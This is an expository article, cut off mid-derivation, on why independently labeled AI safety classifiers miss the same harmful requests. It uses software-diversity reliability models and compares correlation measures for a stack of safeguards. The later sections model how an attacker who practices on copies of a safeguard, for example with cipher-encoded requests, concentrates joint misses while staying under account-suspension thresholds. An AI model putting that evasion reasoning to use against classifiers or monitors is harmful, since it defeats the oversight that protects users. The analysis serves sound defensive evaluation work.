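# How adversarial inputs make separately labeled AI safeguards fail together

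## Why separately labeled safeguards can miss the same requests

An AI safeguard is a component that decides whether to block a request to an AI system or the system's response. A common kind is the harm classifier, a model trained on examples labeled harmful or harmless to sort new requests into those two groups. Developers usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Such a set is called a stack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes production systems in which one detector may screen the incoming prompt and a second model may judge whether a prompt or a response is harmful. Some systems also monitor the main model's internal activations. In the stacks discussed here, any one safeguard can stop a request, so a harmful request gets through only if every safeguard misses it.

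In the simplest case, a company has two harm classifiers and worries that they might share mistakes. It hires two labeling teams, gives each its own requests to label, and keeps the teams from talking to each other. It then trains one classifier on each team's labels. How often will both classifiers miss the same harmful request?

The joint miss rate is the probability that every safeguard misses the same harmful request. Multiplying the individual miss rates gives the independence product, which can stand in for the joint miss rate only if the misses are statistically independent, meaning that a miss by one safeguard gives no information about whether another misses too. For two classifiers that each miss 1% of harmful requests, the independence product is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one in ten thousand.

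People want the probability that all safeguards fail together to equal the product of their individual failure probabilities, because that product can be tiny. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together with probability 0.0000000001, which is far better than the single technique. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, and nine of the techniques add nothing. This billionfold difference comes entirely from the correlation. Independence would also reduce the testing needed. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that it would let an engineer claim a failure probability of one in a million for a three-version safety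 system after showing only one in a hundred for each version.

The 1% applies only to harmful requests, because a miss can happen only on a harmful request. Letting through a harmless request, such as a question about bread recipes, is correct, and blocking it is a false refusal, so two classifiers can make the same error on harmless traffic only by both refusing. The joint miss rate depends on which harmful requests arrive. Some come from people who ask for something harmful in whatever words occur to them, and the distribution of these requests is the natural profile. Others come from people who chose the request because they expected it to get past the safeguards, and the distribution of these is the attack profile. The relevant comparison is between these two profiles, because comparing harmful traffic with ordinary traffic would mix misses with false refusals.

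### Difficulty and the usage profile

Software engineers met this problem long before anyone trained a harm classifier. For systems such as flight control, they had several teams write the same program separately, ran every version on each input, and put the outputs to a vote. To predict the reliability of the result, they borrowed the multiplication rule from hardware, where parts mostly fail by wearing out independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) concluded that this rule fails in nearly every realistic case, even when the teams work independently.

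The model has two random draws. The first is the safeguard that a development process produces. Nobody can predict exactly which classifier will result, since that depends on who does the labeling, which examples they see and how training goes. So we can treat the finished classifier as a random pick from all the classifiers the process might have produced. The second draw is the harmful request that arrives.

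A classifier scores 1 on a request x if it misses x and 0 if it blocks x. The average score over all the classifiers that the process might produce is θ(x), the probability that a classifier drawn at random from the process misses x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ the intensity of coincident errors, and later authors call it the difficulty function. If θ(x) = 0.9, nine out of ten such classifiers would let x through. Difficulty in this sense doesn't measure how serious the harm is, and it depends on the process, so θ may change if the classifiers are built differently.

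The second draw follows the usage profile, Q, which gives the probability that an arriving harmful request falls in any given set of requests. Eckhardt and Lee assume that Q stays fixed and that successive inputs are independent draws from it.

The derivation is short. Fix one request x, and let two classifiers come independently from the same process. Each misses x with probability θ(x), and since neither development influenced the other, the probability that both miss it is

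P(both miss x) = θ(x) · θ(x) = θ(x)².

So for any one request the misses are independent, exactly as the company hoped. Now let the request be random as well, and write X for it. The miss rate of a single classifier is the average difficulty, E[θ(X)], where E stands for the average over Q. The joint miss rate is the average of the squared difficulty, E[θ(X)²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

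joint miss rate = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The first term on the right is the independence product, and the second is the variance of difficulty over the arriving requests. Because a variance is never negative, the independence product is the lowest possible joint miss rate, and the actual rate exceeds it by this variance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of harmful requests are plain enough for every classifier to catch (θ = 0), while the other 2% are hard (θ = 0.5). Each classifier then misses 1% of harmful requests, as in the opening example. But both miss 2% × 0.25 = 0.5%, which is fifty times the 0.01% we would expect if their misses were independent. Once the first classifier has missed a harmful request, the second has a 50% chance of missing it too, even though it misses only 1% of harmful requests overall.

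Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, argues that if one version of a program fails on an input, the input was probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In his example of a computer-controlled aircraft, any team would find it harder to program for the inputs during a landing in severe wind shear than for those during level flight in calm air. Similarly, when two classifiers check the same request, a miss by the first is evidence that the request is difficult, which makes a miss by the second more likely even though the first miss doesn't cause it.

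Littlewood also describes two extreme cases. A second version is worthless if, on every input, either all versions fail or none do. If every input is equally difficult, failures are independent and the second version provides its full benefit. Real systems should lie somewhere between, depending on how much θ varies across inputs.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small example that also shows a limit of the model. A program can receive five possible demands, and a team writing it will produce one of four versions, with the probabilities shown. A 1 marks a failure.

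| | Demand 1 | Demand 2 | Demand 3 | Demand 4 | Demand 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demand (Q) | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty θ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

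A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.0058 squared, or about 0.000034. The true average for two independently written programs is 0.0037, some 110 times as high. A second program still helps, but far less than it would if failures were independent.

The 0.0037 is only an average, and it doesn't describe any of the cases it combines. Programs 2 and 3 fail on exactly the same demands, so if both teams write one of these two, which has a 36% chance, the second version adds nothing. Program 4 never fails together with any of the other three, and 42% of all pairs combine it with one of them. Littlewood and colleagues state explicitly that the model gives averages over everything a process might produce, and that finding out how reliable a particular pair is still requires measuring that pair.

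### When misses are independent

Eckhardt and Lee give the condition for independence in Theorem 2. When the versions are a random sample from the development process and all run on the same randomly chosen inputs, their failures are independent if and only if θ(x) is constant except on a set of inputs with probability zero under Q.

The proof for two versions follows from the formula above. Independence requires the variance term to be zero, which happens only when θ is constant with probability 1. If more than two versions are independent as a group, each pair is also independent, so θ must again be constant. Conversely, if θ is constant, averaging its powers gives the same result as multiplying the averages, so the versions are independent.

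The theorem concerns the unconditional probability, averaged over the versions the teams might build, so one well-matched or badly matched pair does not refute it. Two particular versions may fail on entirely separate inputs even though they come from a process with constant θ. Eckhardt and Lee compare this with a fair coin landing heads twice, which does not show that the coin is biased.

Eckhardt and Lee also warn against reading a low failure rate as a sign of independence. Independence depends on how much θ varies across inputs, however small its average. If every version handles most inputs correctly but a small share of versions fail on the few that remain, their failures cannot be independent. One would expect roughly this pattern from any decent harm classifier, with almost no errors on most requests and more on a few kinds. Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant θ unlikely in most applications.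 *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper about rule-based and model-based gates for AI agents' actions, cites them for the point that varying difficulty alone makes independently developed versions fail together.

For safeguards, the most important feature of the theorem is its dependence on the usage profile Q. Whether two classifiers miss requests independently depends on both the development process and the usage profile, so it can change when the profile does. Suppose a process has θ = 0.01 on every harmful request that people ordinarily send and θ = 0.9 on requests written in some cipher that nobody ordinarily uses. Under the ordinary profile, cipher requests have probability zero, so misses are exactly independent and the joint miss rate is 0.01%. If half of the harmful requests arrive in cipher, each classifier misses 45.5% of all harmful requests. Multiplying the two miss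 rates gives 20.7%, but the true joint miss rate is 40.5%. If all harmful requests arrive in cipher, θ is constant again, so misses are independent and the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

Neither the classifiers nor θ changed in that example. Independence held at both ends, but it gave no protection at the second. We can therefore infer little about one profile from finding independence under another. Even where independence holds, the individual miss rates we multiply together also depend on the profile. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software generally, noting that reliability is always specific to an environment and that an engineer can't tell from tests with one selection of inputs how a program will perform under a different selection.

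### Two methods, two difficulty functions

In the Eckhardt-Lee model both classifiers come from the same process and so share one difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this restriction. They suppose that the manager of a project forces the teams to work differently, for example in different programming languages or with different testing methods. Method A then has a difficulty function θA and method B has its own, θB. For a fixed request the misses are still independent, with joint probability θA(x)θB(x). Averaging over requests gives

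joint miss rate = E[θA(X)] · E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if requests that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions may in theory do better than independent ones.

Suppose method A produces classifiers that miss half of all requests in obscure slang and nothing else, while method B produces classifiers that miss half of all requests framed as fiction and nothing else. Each type makes up 2% of harmful requests, so each classifier misses 1%. If no request is of both types, the two classifiers never miss the same request, and the joint miss rate is zero. If half the slang requests are also framed as fiction, 1% of harmful requests are hard for both classifiers. When each independently misses half of these, the joint miss rate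 is 1% × 0.25 = 0.25%. This is lower than the 0.5% for two classifiers from one method, but even this partial overlap makes the rate twenty-five times the 0.01% expected if the two classifiers' misses were independent across all harmful requests.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They think it likely that the two difficulty functions correlate positively and that they always differ somewhat, so the single-method result is the pessimistic end of the range.

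One comparison favors mixing methods even when the covariance is unknown. If two A versions fail together on average exactly as often as two B versions, then an A version and a B version will on average fail together no more often than either pair. This follows because the average of a product cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two average squares, and here those average squares are equal. Littlewood and Miller proved this for teams working in isolation, and Salako and Strigini extended it to teams exposed to the same outside influences, such as a client moving the deadline for both.

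The condition in that result matters because method B may be very different from A and also much worse. B may then miss the requests that are hard for A more often than a second A classifier would, even though B's own worst failures are on other requests. Littlewood and colleagues describe how a project manager could make this mistake by looking for the method most unlike a good one. A different method is worth having when it does well on the requests that are hard for the first, and being different does not guarantee that.

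### What separate labeling removes

These models were written about programs and programmers, so applying them to harm classifiers is an analogy, but most of it is straightforward. The trained classifier corresponds to a version of a program. The development process is everything that shapes the classifier: the labeling guidelines, the people who apply them, the sample of requests they see, the base model that the developers fine-tune, and the training run. Developers use separate teams to try to make the two classifiers independent draws from this process.

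Training each classifier on its own set of labels does help, because an annotator's mistake then reaches only one of them. If both learned from the same labels, an annotator who wrongly marked a group of harmful requests as harmless would teach the mistake to both. Separate labels also confine to one classifier the effect of a habit that spreads through a labeling team by conversation, such as a tacit agreement to let a certain kind of borderline question pass.

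Even when separate teams do the labeling, some requests remain hard for any team to label correctly, such as a question whose danger only a chemist would notice or one in a dialect that few annotators read. Two teams can therefore get the same request wrong without any contact. Salako and Strigini discuss a similar concern in software, that developers in separate organizations have the same blind spots because they went to similar schools and used the same reference books. They point out that such blind spots do not violate the assumption of independent development. They belong in the model as inputs with high θ. The Eckhardt-Lee result already assumes that the teams are separate, and its variance term remains even when that separation is complete.

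Faulty guidelines can also make both safeguards miss the same requests. If the company's written policy leaves out a category of harm, both teams will label that category harmless, even though they work independently and follow the policy correctly. Isolating the teams further would not fix this and might make it worse. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft partly because the required separation would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps protect against errors in the requirements. Letting a labeling team ask what a phrase in the policy means, and sending the answer to both teams, reduces their isolation but may lower both miss rates enough to outweigh the added dependence.

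To change θ, the company has to change the method as well as the people. It could have one team label requests alone and the other label requests together with the responses they produced, or it could recruit one team from general annotators and the other from specialists in the relevant sciences. The company would have to measure whether such choices produce different difficulty functions, because the Littlewood-Miller model describes only what follows if they do.

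### Where the mapping strains

The analogy is weakest at the base model, because two classifiers with separately made labels may both start from the same pretrained language model, in which case their developments are not independent. Salako and Strigini study such common influences, which include anything uncertain that affects both versions, from a correction to the specification to a shared set of test cases. When there is a common influence, the versions no longer fail independently even on a fixed input. The probability that both fail on x becomes θA(x)θB(x) plus a covariance, this time taken over the possible values of that influence.

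Suppose a company builds both classifiers on one base model, and half of the candidate models decode a certain cipher well while the other half decode it poorly. A classifier misses a request in that cipher with probability 0.1 if its base model decodes the cipher well, and 0.9 if it decodes it poorly. Averaged over the choice of base model, θ = 0.5, so if each classifier's base model were chosen independently, both would miss the request with probability 0.25. Because they share a base model, the probability is instead the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41. This excess of 0.16 arises even for a single fixed request, and the full formula adds it to the covariance over requests.

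The original independence model still applies if we treat a known base model as a fixed part of the process. θ then means the probability of a miss for classifiers built on that base model. Their misses on a fixed request are again independent, provided that they share nothing else, and the base model's weaknesses count as part of the request's difficulty. This description is simpler, but it doesn't make the safeguards block any more requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a related kind of sharing. The safeguards in their stack have almost no training data in common, but they all wrap the same target model, and the difficulty of the harmful behaviors accounts for much of the association between their failures.

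Salako and Strigini offer decoupling as a remedy for some shared influences. If two processes are alike in every respect, replacing a shared influence with two independent draws from the same distribution never increases expected joint failure. For the two classifiers, this would mean using the same selection procedure to choose a base model separately for each. If the processes differ, the guarantee holds only when the shared influence pushes both difficulty functions in the same direction.

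The guarantee also requires each classifier to remain as good on its own as before, which is easy to get wrong. Testing is the standard example. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines how fixing faults makes each version of a program more reliable while possibly making the versions more alike. Two otherwise isolated versions are more likely to fail together if they are tested with the same suite than with separate suites drawn in the same way. Dropping the tests would also remove the common influence, but would presumably leave both versions worse. Similarly, developers of safeguards might use a single collection of jailbreaks to patch both classifiers. Two separate collections of equal quality would be preferable, but one shared collection may well be better than none.

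A second problem for the basic model is randomness within a safeguard. The model treats a finished program as deterministic, so it fails on x every time or never. A safeguard that uses a language model as a judge, and samples the judge's answer, may block a request on one run and miss it on the next. Salako and Strigini mention in a footnote that the model can accommodate this if each version's score becomes a probability instead of a 0 or 1. But that probability is not the same quantity as θ. A value of θ(x) = 0.5 might mean that half of the possible classifiers always miss x and the other half never do, or that every possible classifier misses x on half of its runs. On a single attempt against two independently built safeguards, the joint miss probability is 0.25 either way, as long as their run-to-run randomness is also independent. But someone who resends the same request to the same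 stack gets the same result every time in the first case, and will probably succeed within a few more tries in the second. A developer who runs one classifier on x a thousand times learns only how that classifier behaves. Estimating θ(x) would require many classifiers built separately by the same process.

Eckhardt and Lee also analyze a different arrangement, in which the versions vote and the system fails when a majority of them fail. A stack where one block is enough to stop a request fails only when every safeguard fails. Theorem 2 still applies to such a stack because it concerns the versions' failures and doesn't depend on the voting rule, but the reliability figures are specific to voting. In one of their examples, the average version fails with probability 0.0002, and it takes seventeen voting versions to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five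 would be enough under the independence model. Adding voting versions can even do harm, because on an input with θ above 0.5 the majority is usually wrong, and more versions make a wrong majority more likely.

A stack of n safeguards from one process has a joint miss rate of E[θ(X)ⁿ], which never rises as n grows but may fall very slowly. In the example with 2% of hard requests at θ = 0.5, ten safeguards bring the joint miss rate to about 0.002% (2 × 10⁻⁵), whereas the independence product would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Any request that every classifier from the process would miss gets through however many are added. Extra safeguards can also block more harmless requests, because a single block is enough to refuse a request. Two classifiers that each falsely refuse 1% of harmless requests will together refuse between 1% and 2% of them, and adding more layers can raise that rate but never lower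 it.

The model can't be used to calculate a joint miss rate for an actual stack. Littlewood and colleagues consider θ(x) practically impossible to estimate for a new project, because nobody builds dozens of versions just to estimate it. For two finished classifiers, however, an exact formula gives the joint miss rate without requiring a hypothetical population of classifiers. Let ωA(x) be 1 if classifier A misses x and 0 otherwise, and define ωB(x) likewise. The pair's joint miss rate is the product of their two miss rates plus the covariance of ωA(X) and ωB(X). All three quantities can be estimated by running both classifiers on a sample of harmful requests. The estimates still depend on Q, because they hold for the profile from which the sample came.

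## Measuring coincident failure when the inputs change

A developer who runs two classifiers, A and B, on the same sample of harmful requests gets four counts: requests that both missed, requests that only A missed, requests that only B missed, and requests that neither missed. The developer can combine these counts into a single number in several ways. When the usage profile changes, one of these numbers can rise while another falls.

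### Four measures

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports a test in which two language models judged 560 dangerous actions of the kind an AI agent might propose. Each model missed 59 of them (10.5%), including 29 that both missed.

The joint miss rate is 29/560, or 5.2%. It measures how much harm gets through a stack of these two judges.

The conditional miss rate is the probability that B misses given that A missed, which is the joint miss rate divided by A's miss rate. Here it is 29/59, or 49%. It is useful to someone who already runs A and wonders what B would add. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the gain from adding B as A's miss rate times one minus the conditional miss rate. For the two judges that is 10.5% × 0.51, so adding the second judge lowers the miss rate by about 5.4 percentage points.

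The joint miss rate is 5.2%, about 4.7 times the 1.1% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes independent failures. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) calls this ratio lift. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* calls it the coupling ratio and also converts joint miss rates into an equivalent number of independent layers.

Phi (φ) is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses, with a miss scored as 1 and a block as 0. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation applied to zeros and ones, as *smartcor* (2026) proves. If pA and pB are the two miss rates,

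φ = (joint miss rate − pA · pB) / √(pA(1 − pA) · pB(1 − pB)).

Phi (φ) measures how closely two safeguards duplicate each other's misses. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. For the two judges, φ is 0.43.

If we know the two miss rates, and neither is 0 or 1, any one of the four measures determines the other three. Rearranging the formula for phi, for example, gives

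joint miss rate = pA · pB + φ√(pA(1 − pA) · pB(1 − pB)).

A new usage profile usually changes the miss rates too, and then we can't tell from phi alone whether joint failure has become more or less common. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe how versions of a program fail together, because shared failures are probably more likely on some inputs than on others.

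### Two classifiers under three profiles

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose harmful requests are plain, moderate or hard, with θ = 0.001, 0.05 and 0.8 respectively. A process with these θ values independently produces two classifiers, which face three usage profiles. Under the natural profile, 95% of harmful requests are plain, 4.9% are moderate and 0.1% are hard. Under a mixed attack profile, people look for hard requests and often find them, so 10% are plain, 30% are moderate and 60% are hard. Under an all-hard attack profile, every request is hard.

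For the natural profile, we weight each class's θ by its share to get the miss rate of one classifier, and we weight θ² in the same way to get the joint miss rate:

single miss rate = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0042

joint miss rate = 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.049 × 0.05² + 0.001 × 0.8² = 0.000763.

The other measures follow from these two. The conditional miss rate is 0.000763/0.0042 = 0.18. The independence product is 0.0042² = 0.0000176, which makes the ratio about 43. Because both classifiers have the same miss rate, the square root in the formula for φ simplifies, and φ = (0.000763 − 0.0000176)/(0.0042 × 0.9958) = 0.18.

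The same steps for the mixed attack give

single miss rate = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.495

joint miss rate = 0.1 × 0.001² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.385.

The conditional miss rate is now 0.385/0.495 = 0.78. The independence product is 0.245, so the ratio is 0.385/0.245 = 1.6, and φ = (0.385 − 0.245)/(0.495 × 0.505) = 0.56. In the all-hard attack, each classifier misses 0.8 of the requests, and both miss 0.8² = 0.64 of them. The conditional miss rate is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, the ratio is 0.64/0.64 = 1, and φ = 0 because its numerator is zero.

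| | Natural | Mixed attack | All-hard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain / moderate / hard | 95 / 4.9 / 0.1% | 10 / 30 / 60% | 0 / 0 / 100% |
| Single miss rate | 0.0042 | 0.495 | 0.80 |
| Independence product | 0.0000176 | 0.245 | 0.64 |
| Joint miss rate | 0.00076 | 0.385 | 0.64 |
| Conditional miss rate | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Ratio to independence product | 43 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Phi | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0 |

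The joint miss rate is about 500 times the natural rate under the mixed attack and about 840 times under the all-hard attack. The conditional miss rate also rises under the mixed attack, then rises only slightly further under the all-hard attack. The ratio falls at both steps. Phi triples under the mixed attack, then drops to zero under the all-hard attack.

Raising correlation and raising joint failure are therefore different effects, and in this example the attack consistently produces only the second. Someone who tested the classifiers on the all-hard profile and reported only that their misses had become uncorrelated would be correct, but would omit that the stack lets through 64% of harmful requests.

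### Why phi can fall while joint failure rises

For two classifiers from one process with single miss rate p, the joint miss rate exceeds p² by the variance of difficulty. So phi is

φ = Var(θ(X)) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is zero when the arriving requests are all equally hard, however hard they are.

Under the natural profile, only 0.1% of harmful requests are hard, but they account for 0.0008 of the 0.0042 single miss rate. So once A has missed a request, the probability that it is hard rises from 0.1% to 19%, and the probability that B misses it too rises from 0.4% to 18%. Under the all-hard profile, we already know every request is hard, so A's miss gives us no new information and B's chance of missing stays at 80%.

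Statisticians call this effect range restriction. According to *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026), if two things are correlated because of a common cause, the correlation disappears when we select only cases in which that cause has one value. Here the common cause is difficulty, which the all-hard profile holds fixed. For example, Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated university admissions and found that the correlation between students' characteristics and their later performance depended as much on how students were selected as on causes at work among all the applicants. A weak correlation among admitted students is therefore poor evidence that a characteristic doesn't matter.

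An attacker selects requests, so phi can change in a similar way. Suppose we gradually add hard requests to the natural profile. When the added requests make up 1% of the harmful traffic, phi is already 0.58. It peaks at about 0.75 when their share is around 12%, then falls to 0.66 at 50% and 0.28 at 90%. Across those four shares, the joint miss rate rises from 0.7% to 8%, 32% and 58%. Two researchers could therefore study the same classifiers with different shares of hard requests and disagree about whether a stronger attack raises or lowers the correlation.

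Whether correlation rises from the natural profile to the mixed attack depends on how we measure it. Phi triples over that step, but Yule's Q, an older measure of association that also runs from −1 to 1, falls from 0.97 to 0.85. It then falls to 0. To calculate Q, we multiply the share of requests that both classifiers miss by the share that neither misses, and multiply the share that only A misses by the share that only B misses. Q is the first product minus the second, divided by their sum. The joint miss rate doesn't depend on a choice of correlation measure, since it is the share of harmful requests that get past both classifiers.

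### Two traps in phi

Phi is undefined when either safeguard always misses or never misses, because the numerator and one of the factors under the square root are then both zero. This is likely under attack, since a successful attacker may find requests that one safeguard misses every time. The joint miss rate is still defined in that case and equals the other safeguard's miss rate.

Phi is not much more useful when a safeguard gives almost the same result on every input. In one experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, three times on the same 100 harmful behaviors. About 1% of the attacks succeeded. To see whether the same behaviors got through each time, they calculated phi between each pair of runs and got −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704. Phi is 0.704 if one run has a single success and the other has two,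 including that same one. If the single success had been on a behavior that didn't get through in the other run, phi would have been −0.014.

Phi also depends on what the researcher counts as a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two other safeguards on 800 attack prompts, and neither blocked any of them. If a miss means a failure to block, both safeguards missed every time, so phi is undefined. But the study counted a miss when the final response was harmful. Both safeguards passed the model's responses through unchanged, so phi was exactly 1.

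The other trap is that phi cannot reach 1 when the two miss rates differ. If pA is the smaller rate, the most it can be is

φmax = √(pA(1 − pB) / (pB(1 − pA))).

Suppose A misses 1% of harmful requests, B misses 20%, and B misses everything that A misses. The conditional miss rate is 100%, so adding B to A catches no more harmful requests. But phi is only 0.20, which most readers would take for a weak association. An attack can lower the maximum possible phi by making the two miss rates unequal. If both classifiers miss 1% of harmful requests and an attacker then finds requests that raise B's miss rate to 90% without affecting A's, the maximum falls from 1 to 0.03.

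In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main attack on another target model, the guard model let through 3% of attempts, and a filter that looks for improbable text let through 72%. Phi between the two, based on which behaviors succeeded when each safeguard was attacked separately, was 0.110, compared with 0.488 to 0.646 for pairs without the guard. But phi can't go above about 0.11 when the miss rates are 3% and 72%, so this pair was roughly as correlated as it could be. The low phi is therefore not evidence that the guard and the filter had different weaknesses.

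Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024) argue in *Measuring Dependence between Events* that this problem arises because phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, which requires equal probabilities. In their view, phi should not be used as a measure of dependence. Their example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, when 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23, while Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by its largest possible value given the two event probabilities, is 0.83.

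For safeguards with positively correlated misses, Cole's coefficient equals phi divided by its ceiling, a ratio that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* reports alongside phi. It would correctly be 1 in the example where B misses everything that A misses. In the three-profile example, the two classifiers have equal miss rates, so the ceiling is already 1 and Cole's coefficient matches phi, going from 0.18 to 0.56 to 0.

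Phi also has a lower limit, which is very close to zero for good safeguards. If two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful requests and never miss the same one, their joint miss rate is zero, the best possible, but their phi is only −0.01. Few experiments could distinguish that from the phi of 0 that independence would give.

### Does a ratio of 1 under attack show that the safeguards are good?

The ratio in the all-hard column is exactly 1, so the misses there are independent. The company hired two separate labeling teams hoping for this independence, so someone could take the result as good news.

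The misses are independent under that profile, as Theorem 2 requires, but independence gives little protection when each classifier misses most requests, as in the earlier cipher example. The second classifier stops only 20% of the requests that get past the first. Under the natural profile, it stops 82% of such requests, even though the ratio is high, at 43.

High miss rates also push the ratio toward 1 whether or not the safeguards are independent. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules* (2013) shows that the ratio can't exceed 2 if one of the events has probability 0.5, or 10 if one has probability 0.1. For two safeguards with the same miss rate, the limit is one divided by that rate, which is about 238 in the natural column, 2.0 in the mixed column and 1.25 in the all-hard column. Even two identical classifiers, which always miss together, would have a ratio of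 only 1.25 if each missed 80% of requests. A ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence of independence when miss rates are high.

In the extreme case, a safeguard that blocks nothing has a ratio of exactly 1 with any partner that sometimes misses, because the joint miss rate and the independence product both equal the partner's miss rate. Its misses are statistically independent of the partner's, but that is no reason to buy a safeguard that blocks nothing.

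Eckhardt and Lee use two similar coins to distinguish how often failures happen from how much they depend on each other. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, and both land tails together with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. If tails is a failure, failures are very common here but barely dependent.

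*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* provides a less artificial case. It tested a set of hand-written rules on dangerous actions in a domain the rules weren't designed for, and the rules missed 52.9% of those actions. The paper warns that a layer like this, no matter how independent it is, lets through about half of what the other layer misses.

The ratio also doesn't work for choosing between stacks. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests independently have a ratio of 1, and two identical safeguards that each miss 1% have a ratio of 100, but both pairs let through 1% of harmful requests. An operator who cares about harmful requests getting through has no reason to prefer either pair, at least until the profile changes.

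Because failures are independent under the all-hard profile, each additional classifier from the same process stops another 20% of whatever the others miss. Adding classifiers therefore keeps reducing the joint miss rate, but very slowly. The company would need 33 classifiers in total to match the 0.00076 that two achieve on natural traffic, and every one could add false refusals.

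## How an attacker's choice of inputs concentrates joint misses

The previous section assumed attack profiles with 60% and 100% hard requests. A real attacker has no list of hard requests and can't see θ, but can try requests and keep the ones that get through. This alone moves the profile toward hard requests.

### Selection as reweighting

Suppose the attacker can test inputs beforehand on a practice copy, a safeguard built by the same process as the deployed one. The copy and the deployed safeguard are independent draws from that process, so they may miss different requests. The attacker samples harmful requests from the usage profile Q, tries each one on the copy and discards those it blocks.

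A request x survives this test with probability θ(x), so its probability among the survivors is proportional to θ(x)Q(x). If the attacker has k independent copies and keeps only the requests that all of them miss, that probability is proportional to θ(x)ᵏQ(x). Dividing by E[θ(X)ᵏ], the share of all requests that survive, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Now let the attacker send the survivors to a stack of m fresh safeguards from the same process. They all miss x with probability θ(x)ᵐ. Averaging this over the survivors gives

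joint miss rate after selection = E[θ(X)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / E[θ(X)ᵏ].

Both averages on the right still use the original profile Q. With no practice copies (k = 0), the denominator is 1 and the formula reduces to the Eckhardt-Lee result E[θ(X)ᵐ]. With one copy and one deployed safeguard, it gives E[θ(X)²]/E[θ(X)], the conditional miss rate from the previous section. So the conditional miss rate a developer measures between two such safeguards is also the miss rate one of them would have against an attacker who had practiced on the other.

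In the three-class example, with two deployed classifiers and natural traffic as the starting point, selection has these effects:

| Practice copies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain / moderate / hard | 95 / 4.9 / 0.1% | 23 / 58 / 19% | 0.1 / 16 / 84% | 0 / 1.2 / 98.8% |
| Tries per surviving request | 1 | 238 | 1,310 | 1,930 |
| Single miss rate | 0.0042 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Joint miss rate | 0.00076 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
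| Phi | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

The first copy blocks nearly all the plain requests. Most of the remaining requests are moderate, because moderate requests were originally 49 times as common as hard ones. The second copy blocks most of the moderate ones, and hard requests, which were originally one in a thousand, now make up 84% of what the attacker sends. Phi rises and then falls, as it did when we added hard requests by hand, while the joint miss rate rises throughout.

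Practicing on copies of the classifiers reduces how many requests the attacker sends to the live system, but increases how many the attacker has to draw. Without practice, the attacker draws about 1,310 requests for each one that gets past both deployed classifiers, and sends them all to the live system. With one copy, the attacker draws about 1,930 and sends about eight. With two copies, the attacker draws about 2,440 and sends about two. The number of draws rises because each copy also blocks some requests that the deployed stack would have missed. An operator who suspends accounts after a dozen blocked requests would probably stop an attacker who doesn't practice, but might never notice one who does.

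### Why more practice never lowers the joint miss rate

The rise in the table doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the example. Call the profile after k copies Qₖ, and write Eₖ and Covₖ for averages and covariances over it. One more copy reweights Qₖ by θ, so the joint miss rate of m fresh safeguards goes from Eₖ[θᵐ] to Eₖ[θᵐ⁺¹]/Eₖ[θ]. The difference is

Eₖ[θᵐ⁺¹]/Eₖ[θ] − Eₖ[θᵐ] = Covₖ(θ, θᵐ) / Eₖ[θ].

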